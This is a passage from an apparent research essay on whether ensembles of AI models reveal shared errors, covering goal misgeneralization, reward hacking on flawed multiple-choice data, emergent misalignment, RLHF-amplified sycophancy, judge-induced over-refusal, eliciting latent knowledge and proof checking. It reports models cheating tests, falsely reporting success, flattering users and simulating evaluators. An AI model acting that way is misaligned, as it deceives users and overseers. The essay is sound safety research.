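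Of 512 agents trained with different random seeds to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. If that agent were the one in use, comparing it with almost any other agent would expose its unusual preference. But if it were the only agent with the intended goal, an ensemble of five would almost never include it.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that the goals of maze agents depend systematically on their training. They trained agents in one or two stages to reach objects of particular colors and shapes, then had them choose between unfamiliar pairs of objects. A simple model predicted the choices well from an agent's training history. Goals learned in the first stage often persisted through the second, and reversing the stages could change the final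 preferences. This supports the skeptics when the members of an ensemble share a training history, but it also suggests that different histories could produce different goals. Each agent had only one seed, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much chance matters.

### What is known about language models

Few researchers have tested whether separately trained language models acquire the same unintended goal. The clearest recent demonstration comes from Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), whose experiment in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* closely resembles CoinRun. They turned 1,266 grade-school math problems into multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A, then used reinforcement learning to train ten models from three families on them. They rewarded only correct answers, but a model could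 find these either by solving the problem or by choosing A. They then tested the models on new questions with the options shuffled.

Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82 to 31 percent, and it chose A 94 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-1.5B, from a different developer, chose A about 99 percent of the time and answered only 26 percent of questions correctly. The two models could therefore disagree on at most about 7 percent of the questions, so a router comparing them would accept most of their errors. Several larger Qwen2.5 models kept solving the problems after the same training, so adding one of them to the comparison would expose many of the errors.

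Some of the affected models could still do the math. Qwen2.5-3B worked out the right answer but chose the wrong option on 66 percent of test questions according to an AI judge, or 19 percent according to a stricter numerical check. In one case, it correctly calculated a price difference of $2, which was option D, but answered A. Comparing a model's reasoning with its own answer can therefore catch some errors that comparing two models' answers misses.

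Mishra and colleagues gave every model the same deliberately flawed questions. Different developers' models would share such a shortcut only if their separate training data contained the same flaw, or if the models independently tended toward the shortcut.

Other experiments measure how seeds affect performance on new kinds of input, without identifying a goal. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times, changing only the seed, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test data, all 100 versions scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. They disagreed on pairs of sentences with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where accuracy ranged from zero to 66.2 percent. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language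 Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), one group of these models used grammar, while the other relied on something close to counting shared words.

Yang and Park (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They pretrained 278 small networks on relations between the locations of cities, changing only the seed, and then fine-tuned them to calculate angles. In each fine-tuning example, the cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. On new examples of that kind, the median network was 89 percent accurate. On examples that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 percent, and only 15 networks reached 30 percent. Five networks chosen at random would have about a 24 percent chance of including at least one of those 15. Changing only the fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less,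 so fine-tuned copies of one base model tended to succeed or fail together. But Yang and Park measured accuracy rather than disagreement, and networks that fail in different ways would still disagree.

BERT and these networks are tiny by current standards. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the next-word predictions of larger models trained with different seeds became more alike late in training, while those of the smallest models did not. It is unknown whether unintended goals converge in the same way.

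Emergent misalignment provides some indirect evidence. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code or other narrow harmful data can cause it to misbehave broadly. Unlike in CoinRun, the training examples are themselves bad, but *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups both under unintended generalization. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) searched 29 learning schedules, all for one model and one type of data, for training runs that learned the narrow task equally well with less broad misalignment, and found no convincing example.

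The similarity may extend to the models' inner workings. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned one base model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They ranked the model's attention heads, components that move information between words, by how much each contributed to the misalignment. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three versions. Restoring the base model's output at each version's top five heads cut the rate of misaligned answers from 39 to 23 percent for the medical version, 51 to 13 percent for the financial one and 42 to 11 percent for the sports one. An ensemble of such fine-tuned copies could therefore share a failure even if each had learned from different data. The experiment did not test whether models with separate pretraining would also share it.

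## Mistakes shared by everyone who gives the feedback

In CoinRun the reward was correct, but the agents learned the wrong goal from it. The feedback itself can also be wrong. Suppose a company asks people to rate answers to medical questions, and the raters tend to prefer a confident answer to a correct but hesitant one. A reward model trained on their ratings will score confidence highly, so any model trained against it will get a higher reward for sounding sure. A second company's models will learn the same habit if its raters have the same tendency. When all these models confidently give the same wrong answer, comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

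### Random and systematic errors

Raters also make random errors when they slip, misread or get tired. Pooling several ratings removes most of these errors. If each rater independently picks the better of two answers 70 percent of the time, a majority of five raters picks it 84 percent of the time, and a majority of 25 about 98 percent.

If 70 percent of all raters hold a misconception that makes the worse answer look better, a majority vote among 25 raters will choose the worse answer about 98 percent of the time. Because the error is systematic, adding raters makes the wrong verdict more likely. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on human supervision, traces such errors to causes including limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. Repeating a question doesn't correct these errors, so *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*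 looks for protocols that reach a safe answer by asking people different questions.

Where the errors fall can matter more than how many there are. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed some of the human preferences used to train two reward models. Reversing a random 10 percent lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing 30 percent left the reward signal largely intact when Wu chose the pairs with the clearest preferences, but nearly eliminated it when Wu chose those with the weakest preferences.

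People's judgments on unfamiliar text may also be easy to sway. Wu asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants missed 91 percent of these swaps, and some praised the answer they had rejected. If raters' judgments depend on how a page presents the answers, a design used for all raters could push them in the same direction, though the experiment does not show that this happens.

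### What human raters reward

The best-studied bias of this kind favors sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when they are wrong. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created several personas of one model, GPT-5.4-mini, by giving it different instructions. All the personas scored 53 to 54 percent on ordinary exam questions. A simulated user then repeatedly argued for wrong answers to another set of questions. The persona told to put accuracy first ended up right 82 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the model without special instructions and 9 percent for the most sycophantic persona.

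Next, 200 people each discussed three policy topics with one of the personas. On a five-point scale, they gave the accurate persona 3.7 for respect and the most sycophantic one 4.5. They also trusted the accurate persona less than the model without special instructions (3.7 against 4.3). The study doesn't show that people prefer false answers, because the policy topics had no answer key and participants may have marked the accurate persona down for its tone. Participants also didn't rate the sycophantic personas significantly higher than the uninstructed model, which was already fairly agreeable, so beyond some level, more flattery may not raise ratings.

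Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also rated sycophantic answers about 9 percent higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI and picked one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was picked by 54.6 percent. Those who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Nearly half picked a different AI, so raters do disagree about flattery, but a reward model trained on their pooled choices would still tend to favor it.

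Raters can also err in the same direction because they have all read the same plausible answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 people 48 questions about surgery, two areas of law and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, knew its answers were usually right, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also got research suggestions from GPT-4.

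Participants' final accuracy was 73 percent with the suggestions and 74 percent without. GPT-4 was right on 75 percent of the questions, so accepting every answer unchecked would have worked as well. Their research made participants more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers as well as its right ones, though less so for the wrong ones. Several explained that they had found nothing that contradicted the AI. Using these judgments as feedback would have rewarded many of GPT-4's mistakes.

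### How training strengthens a shared preference

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes how a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a model. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model against a reward model built from human choices.

Take a question in which the user expresses a false belief, and let P be the probability that raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects the mistake. The standard reward model represents this preference as a difference in reward:

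Δ = log(P / (1 − P))

Ideal training reweights each answer by e^(βr), as in the analysis by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, where r is the reward and β (their 1/λ) is the strength of the optimization. In the simplest case, all agreeing answers have one reward and all correcting answers another. The odds that the model agrees with the user are then multiplied by

e^(βΔ) = (P / (1 − P))^β

If raters prefer the agreeing answer 62 percent of the time and β is 4, training raises the odds of agreeing about sevenfold. A model that agreed with the user's false belief 30 percent of the time before training will do so 75 percent of the time afterward. Two such models must agree with the user on the same questions at least half the time, even if they have nothing else in common. But a model that initially agreed only 1 percent of the time will reach just 7 percent, so comparing it with either of the other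 two would expose most of that model's sycophantic answers. The same feedback therefore produces the same error mainly in models that were already unsure of the facts.

Collecting opinions from both sides of a dispute does not remove this bias, because raters may favor whichever side the user takes. To see how common it is, Shapira and colleagues took many questions that contained a user's mistake, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made a model more sycophantic on these questions and less sycophantic on the rest, which were the majority. The rates were similar for reward models with different architectures, but this doesn't establish that the models favored agreement on the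 same questions, and comparing them can reveal the bias only on questions where they differ.

There is less direct evidence that training on human judgments makes models more convincing without making them more correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after such training while correctness barely changed. But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of this result to major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They still accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. Zhou's math experiment did find a gap between approval and correctness, but the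 judge was a model.

Feedback that improves a model can still leave it with errors that are harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues expect optimization to concentrate AI agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and reviewers can recognize 80 of them. If training removes 72 of those 80 and none of the others, 28 errors remain, and reviewers would miss 20 of them. A second model trained with the same reviewers would also be left mostly with errors they can't recognize, though not necessarily on the same questions.

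### A blind spot passed from judge to student

Yue and Vance ran the most detailed experiments on how a supervisor's mistakes spread. Their strict judges taught two models to withhold the capitals of former states. Because the judges were models and the harm was over-refusal, the experiments can't show how human biases spread. But they allowed Yue and Vance to change a few verdicts while leaving everything else alone, which would be hard to do with human raters.

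The 814 training runs used two student models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. An accepted answer scored 1 point, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Answering therefore had a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer.

One set of 750 training questions included 17 about capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 of them correctly before training, and a judge based on Qwen3.5-9B rejected 11 of those answers. The judge rated the rejected answers as probably correct, but at the strictest setting it accepted only answers it rated above 98 percent. It gave "Rome", for example, a 96 percent probability of being the right capital of the Roman Republic. After training, Llama refused to name 98 percent of the 187 former-state capitals that it could name before and that had not appeared in training, compared with only 1 percent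 of present-day capitals.

To test whether the twelve verdicts caused this, Yue and Vance replaced the live judge with a fixed list of verdicts copied from another strict judge. They then varied only how many of the twelve correct answers the list rejected.

| Correct answers rejected, out of twelve | Known capitals Llama then refused | Known capitals Qwen then refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
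| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

A more lenient list accepted about as many answers as the answer key did. With that list, rejecting all twelve instead of none raised Llama's refusals from 5 to 90 percent. The students also exaggerated their judges' verdicts. Under the four strict judges, Llama refused 62 to 95 percent of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted.

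Accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the loss. Yue and Vance compared the judges' students with students that said "I don't know" equally often but whose grader had rejected correct answers at random. Per 100 new questions, the judges' students refused 25.5 that they could have answered, and the others refused 26.6. The judges had mainly changed which questions the students refused. After training with the judges, Llama also refused 83 percent of the questions about which country a place is in that it had reliably answered before, compared with 42 percent after training with random rejections.

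Qwen lost 85 percent of these capitals and Llama 95 percent under the majority vote of five judges, even though the vote was better than any single judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A looser vote might have done less damage. When Yue and Vance relaxed the vote until it accepted as many wrong answers as moderately strict single judges, it rejected only two to four of the twelve answers, while the single judges rejected four to eight. They did not train a student with this version.

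Random rejections also did harm, because random errors average out only if they are balanced, and these all pushed in one direction. A flawed answer key for one dataset rejected almost 40 percent of correct answers, often because the wording differed from the key. An answer with a 75 percent chance of being right then earned less than 0.5 points on average, so "I don't know" scored higher. Llama came to refuse 70 percent of new questions in that dataset, and four of six Qwen runs refused every question.

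#### Agreement without a judge

Yue and Vance also obtained a result that favors agreement as a signal. For each training question, they sampled 32 answers from the untrained student. If at least 20 matched, they rewarded the student for giving the matching answer. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". This method used no judge and no correct answers.

On new questions, its students' scores differed by an average of 0.2 points from those of students trained with the answer key, on a scale where 100 means every answer is right and 50 means the student always abstains. The students also still gave about nine in ten of the former-state capitals they had answered correctly before training. The untrained models had given these capitals consistently, so their own agreement was a better guide than the judges' verdicts.

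But a model can also be consistently wrong. When Qwen gave the same answer to a TriviaQA question 20 to 25 times out of 32, that answer was right only 47 percent of the time. Rewarding such answers taught it to guess too often, and it finished 3.4 points behind the students trained with the answer key. Requiring 27 matching answers fixed this, but finding that threshold required some labeled questions.

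### Which comparisons can expose a fault in the feedback

Comparing models from different developers may not help if both learned from the same faulty feedback. With the same strict judge, Qwen refused 82 percent of the former-state capitals it had known and Llama refused 98 percent, so a router comparing them would usually have received two refusals. Changing the judge did not help much either. Llama refused 89 to 98 percent of the capitals, depending on which of the four strict judges was used, so any two of these Llama students would both have refused at least 80 percent. Users can at least see that a refusal leaves their question unanswered, but they get no such warning when two sycophantic models confirm the same false belief.

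At the more lenient setting, the judges did differ. Llama refused 42 and 38 percent of the capitals when trained with two of them, but only 3 and 7 percent when trained with the other two. Comparing a student from each group would have exposed much of the loss. A much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused no loss, so a student trained with it would have disagreed with the others on nearly every capital they refused. To catch this kind of error, varying an ensemble's supervisors matters more than varying its networks.

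Another option is to compare a model with its earlier version. The untrained Llama answered all 187 capitals correctly, so this comparison would flag every one that the trained Llama refused. It would also flag changes the developers wanted, such as refusals of questions the model used to get wrong. With the strict judge, the trained Llama refused about 60 percent of all new questions, too many for people to check one by one. Yue and Vance recommend sorting refusals by kind of question, which makes a missing category easy to see. They also suggest having the judge score the untrained model's consistent answers before training begins, and looking for kinds of question where the judge rejects most of them.

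Wu's tests of fifteen models from eight providers suggest that the choice of comparison also matters for model judges. Each model first chose the better of two answers. When Wu calmly told the models that they had chosen the other answer, nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false claim in 4 to 33 percent of cases. Comparing the models could expose that weakness. But when Wu pressed the models to change their choice, the typical model gave in 91 percent of the time, so most would have made the same mistake.

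A flag also helps little if its reviewer shares the bias that caused the error. Suppose one model confirms a user's false belief and another corrects it. The disagreement sends the case to a reviewer, who may find the first answer more helpful for the same reason the original raters did. If the developer then trains on that decision, the second model will learn to agree with the user too, and the next case of this kind may not raise a flag.

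## Errors on tasks too hard for humans to check

Even an unbiased reviewer may be unable to settle a disagreement. Suppose two models read a 400-page safety analysis of a new AI system, and one concludes the system is safe while the other concludes it is dangerous. If nobody can follow the analysis, people learn only that one of the models is wrong. If both models had called the system safe, nobody could have confirmed that either.

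The earlier example of two models that accept 10 and 5 percent of false claims shows how much depends on the reviewer. If their errors are independent, then out of 1,000 false claims both models accept 5, and they disagree on 140. A reviewer who settles a share a of the disagreements correctly leaves this many errors:

5 + 140·(1 − a)

A reviewer who settles every disagreement correctly leaves 5 errors, while one who guesses leaves 75, more than the 50 that the better model makes alone. Review therefore helps only if the reviewer settles more than about 68 percent of disagreements correctly, or about 75 percent if the models' errors have a correlation of 0.3.

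People can sometimes use a disagreement without settling it. For example, a developer could refuse to release any system when models give conflicting answers about its safety, although this policy would also block some safe systems.

### What makes a task hard to supervise

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Experts reliably agree on whether someone has completed a crisp task, such as proving a theorem. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, but people can still judge some of them well. For example, most people can tell whether a photo shows a bus, even if they can't say exactly how. A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

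Many tasks in alignment research are too hard for humans to check. Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause serious harm and watch what it does, so they study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone must then judge what the results imply about the powerful model, and no benchmark can score that judgment. Research on making models more capable has less of this problem, because a benchmark usually shows quickly whether a change worked.

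Human researchers also make errors that nobody notices, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to contain more of them. Besides the pressure to please reviewers and the correlated outputs of similar agents, they give several reasons:

- AI agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested for secret goals.
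- Agents can produce more research than people have time to read closely.
- Agents may invent the measures that later studies optimize, which would spread a flaw in one measure to all those studies.
- Some arguments may rely on concepts that people cannot follow.

Links between studies can also be hard to see, because a group of studies can depend on one another even if no two of them are correlated. A new model ability can undermine many studies at once. For example, if a model learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable.

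These are predictions based on errors that people did catch. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. Comparing models should also help with some of the expected errors more than others. If a second model objected to the file name, a reviewer would see the problem at once, but the reviewer could not judge an objection to an argument that no person can follow.

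### Asking a model what it knows

Reviewers could ask a model that knows more than they do, but they would need some reason to trust its answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem of getting a model to report facts that it knows but people cannot observe. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve plans whose predicted video looks good. A complicated plan might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense have worked out that the tampering would happen.

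Its developers could add a reporter, a part of the system that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They would train it on simple scenarios in which people know the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

- A direct translator puts the system's own knowledge into words.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

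The direct translator and the human simulator both give the right answer whenever people would judge correctly. If the training labels contain a human mistake, the human simulator fits them better because it copies the mistake. If tampering hid the diamond's disappearance from people, the direct translator would report that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator would report that it is safe.

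An ensemble with both kinds of reporter would therefore disagree exactly when people were being fooled, so people could reject the plan without knowing which reporter was right. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a contest proposal for building such an ensemble. Each reporter would see a random part of the system's internal activity, in the hope that some would see enough to translate it but too little to simulate a person. The Center's counterexample is a system in which simulation needs much less information than translation, so almost any part large enough for an honest reporter would also be large enough for a human simulator. The method could therefore fail, though the counterexample doesn't establish that it would fail in real systems.

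### The impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that no feedback based only on a model's behavior can guarantee honesty. They call an answer honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable, and truthful if it is correct. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken offside call is honest but not truthful.

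Let Y be the true answer to a question, E the evaluator's best guess and D the agent's answer. During training, the agent earns one point if D equals E and nothing otherwise. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose the evaluator never makes a mistake in training. The agent's best guess about Y is then always the same as its best guess about E.
2. The goal "give the most probable value of Y" and the goal "say what the evaluator will conclude" therefore call for the same answers throughout training, and both earn the highest possible score.
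3. In at least one situation outside training, the evaluator would be wrong. The two goals call for different answers there.
4. An agent that always pursues the second goal performs perfectly in training. If the training method has no preference among agents that perform perfectly, it may produce this one.

Friedl and colleagues call this agent an evaluation simulator. In their example, the agent judges whether code works, and the evaluator is a human engineer.

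| Code | Engineer's verdict | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works (training) | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Has an obvious bug (training) | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Has a bug too subtle for the engineer (new) | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

The proof is a special case of a general result about goal misgeneralization. That result also applies to the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin.

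A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes in training. If an agent can predict a mistake, it gets more reward by repeating it than by giving the answer it believes, so every perfectly capable agent repeats it. This result is the more worrying one for ensembles, because capable members with the same evaluator and the same information would all repeat the same mistakes. Unpredictable mistakes need not have this effect, just as the arbitrary errors in Yue and Vance's experiments did not spread to new questions. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, an ensemble could contain honest agents, evaluation simulators or both.

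Both theorems assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that each question asks for the value of one of them. The companion theorem also assumes that the agent's answer affects nothing except its score.

The most questionable assumption is that training doesn't favor any perfectly performing agent over another. Real training has inductive biases that might favor honesty. Christiano, Cotra and Xu find it plausible that a system that already understands a situation would most naturally answer by putting that understanding into words. The theorem rules out certainty that an agent is honest, but it doesn't establish how likely a dishonest agent is.

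#### Looking inside the model

The theorem doesn't cover feedback based on a model's internal activity, and Friedl and colleagues suggest studying such methods. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes one experiment of this kind, on models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes of the models' middle layers could usually recover the correct answer even when the output was wrong. But the researchers had planted the errors and knew the right answers. If people could label only easy questions, a probe might also learn to detect what a person would believe.

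*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence based only on behavior. The paper infers each model's belief about a case from many different answers, then compares it with a single probability stated by the model. For the best models, the stated probability had over 90 percent of the predictive power of the inferred belief. Strong models' stated probabilities are therefore largely consistent with their other answers, but an evaluation simulator could be just as consistent.

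### Polling models without an answer key

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether a group of language models can find the truth by voting when nothing outside the group can check the answer. They used five open models from three families, with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 25 times, for a total of 125 votes per question. The test included 100 yes-or-no questions each on general facts, common sense and future events, and 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The researchers knew the answers but did not give the models any way to check them.

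They compared five ways to combine the votes. The simplest was a majority vote, and others gave more weight to confident answers or to answers the models expected to be popular. The "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. Suppose 80 percent of people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect 95 percent to agree with them. The other 20 percent know it is Harrisburg and expect 80 percent to say Philadelphia. The average prediction for Philadelphia is 92 percent, but it gets only 80 percent of the votes, so the rule picks Harrisburg.

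No rule consistently beat a single answer from a single model. On questions about future events, all five rules did no better than chance. On the expert-level questions, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular rule's answer was right 80 percent of the time, though 35 questions are too few for a precise estimate. The rule works only when a minority knows the truth and expects the majority to be wrong, which was rare among the models.

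The models were better at predicting one another's answers than at finding the truth. When asked what percentage of language models would say yes, they gave estimates that closely tracked the actual votes. Their confidence in their own answers was only weakly related to whether those answers were right. A model could predict the votes well just by assuming that others would answer as it did, so the result doesn't show that models reason about one another. The result still makes the evaluation simulator more plausible when the evaluator is another language model, because predicting the evaluator may be easier than finding the answer.

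Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also gave models random 32-character strings and asked them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet the choices of some pairs of models correlated at up to 0.35. The researchers attribute this to shared inductive biases. It might partly reflect a common preference for certain letters, which would matter little on questions the models can answer.

The study tested voting, not human review of disagreements, and its yes-or-no format made shared errors more likely. Two models that are both wrong on a yes-or-no question must give the same answer, whereas open-ended answers can be wrong in different ways. When several models failed the same problem from MATH, a set of competition problems, they gave the same wrong answer 53 percent of the time. Harder problems did not make wrong answers more uniform, at least in mathematics. When a model's most frequent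 answer was wrong, that answer made up 65 to 87 percent of its wrong answers on MATH, but only 20 to 63 percent on AIME, a harder competition.

### Proofs that computers can check

Mathematics also shows that people can confirm an answer without understanding it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked against the basic rules of logic, usually by computer. Lean is a widely used language for writing such proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks them.

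On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge had produced it with the AI model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code and came with no readable paper. A written version would run to about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) after four checks:

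1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people ran the code and got the same result without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

People had to judge mathematics only in the first check, which covered a short statement rather than millions of lines of argument. Because the checker provided a source of truth outside the group of models, nobody had to ask whether other models agreed with Claude or shared its blind spots.

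#### When the anchor slips

A proof checker verifies only the statement it is given. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, 290 of them with Lean code. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard reported that for about 38 of those 290, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

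The Lean code may also prove the right theorem with a different argument from the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, report that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. When the two proofs differ, a successful Lean check is evidence for the theorem but not for the written argument.

Independent checkers can also agree on a wrong result. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written by different people in a different language. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs. The kernel failed to check one expression, and nanoda checked it but missed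 what was wrong with it.

De Moura, who created Lean, concludes that independent checking still works, because getting a false proof past both programs took two separate bugs, and nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. Paulson (2026) is less convinced, writing in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a false proof that the main kernel had accepted. This is weak evidence against independent checkers, since false proofs rarely get past the kernel.

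This dispute had a clear resolution, unlike a dispute about a safety analysis. Three days after Kumar's post, another user reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plain contradiction, which no sound checker should accept, and Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of the report. They later added con-leche, a checker with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a contradiction. De Moura notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that this proof assumes standard set theory is consistent and does not rule out bugs in the software that runs the checker. A second version in another programming language reduces that risk. Con-leche was among the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

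### Which alignment questions have an anchor

Some questions in alignment research have external anchors, but these often settle only part of what developers need to know.

| Question | Possible anchor | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Does a theorem about training follow from its assumptions? | A proof checker | Whether the assumptions fit real models |
| Does a monitoring program meet its specification? | Software tests or a formal proof | Whether the specification covers every danger |
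| Does an experiment give the reported result? | Running it again | What the result implies about other models |
| Will a new model pursue a hidden goal after release? | Its later behavior | How to find out before it does harm |
| How strongly do ten related studies support a model's safety? | None available in time | How far the studies share the same mistakes |

A proof checker can't settle the last two questions today because they have no accepted formal statements. Mathlib contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis before Claude proved it, but there is no comparable definition of a neural network with a hidden goal. Friedl and colleagues define honesty formally, but their definition depends on the probabilities an agent assigns to different answers, which developers usually can't read from a network.

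Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying hard-to-supervise tasks using problems with known answers. In one approach, non-experts judge work that experts can check. In another, AI agents tackle research problems that scientists solved after the agents' training data ended. Researchers could use both to measure how often several models agree on a wrong conclusion and how often reviewers settle a disagreement correctly. But experts can check all these problems, so the results may not carry over to questions that nobody can check.

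## First reply: train models to differ where the data leave room

When training data fit several rules equally well, developers can deliberately train models to learn different ones, so that the models give different answers in new situations. An error that all the models would otherwise have shared then becomes a visible disagreement, which a person can settle.

The strongest form of this reply is that if retrained CoinRun agents all run past the coin because "go right" is easier to learn, as the skeptics say, a penalty for agreeing can offset that tendency. People then only have to recognize the right behavior when the models behave in two different ways, without knowing in advance that coins will be the problem. Keeping a few deliberately different rules is a practical substitute for keeping every rule that fits the data, which Shah and colleagues proposed.

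This reply does not address every shared error. If raters consistently rewarded flattery, a model that never flatters would not fit their ratings, so a search limited to models that do fit would not find it.

### Varied data and varied models

"Diverse training" can mean varying the data, which can rule out a wrong goal, or varying the models, which can expose one. Langosco and colleagues varied the data by moving the coin in some CoinRun training levels.

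*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for such levels. In its example, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1 percent of the training mazes, and each maze offers a reward of at most 1, a mouse that always runs to that corner falls short of the best possible average reward by at most 0.01. Real training rarely reaches the exact optimum, so it may produce this mouse.

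In their alternative, an adversary tries to choose mazes where the agent has high regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. Against the corner-seeking mouse, it keeps choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere, which can raise the mouse's regret from 0.01 to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if an agent comes within some margin of the best possible result against this adversary, it also comes within that margin of the best possible reward on any mix of the available mazes. In their experiments, this training produced the wrong goal less often than training on random mazes, but still produced it sometimes.

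The guarantee assumes a correct reward in every maze the adversary picks. For tasks without an automatic score, people would have to judge the agent's behavior during training in every situation the adversary picks. Varying the models requires less human judgment, because people only have to label a new situation if the models disagree about it.

### Why ordinary ensembles may agree too much

Changing only the random seed also varies the models, but the resulting disagreement may add little to what a single network already reveals. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, split an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts:

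ensemble uncertainty = disagreement between members + average uncertainty of a single member

They measure uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which is zero for a network that is certain. The table applies the formula to two networks that classify a photo as a cat or a dog.

| First network | Second network | Ensemble uncertainty | Disagreement | Average member's uncertainty |
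|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% cat | 100% dog | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
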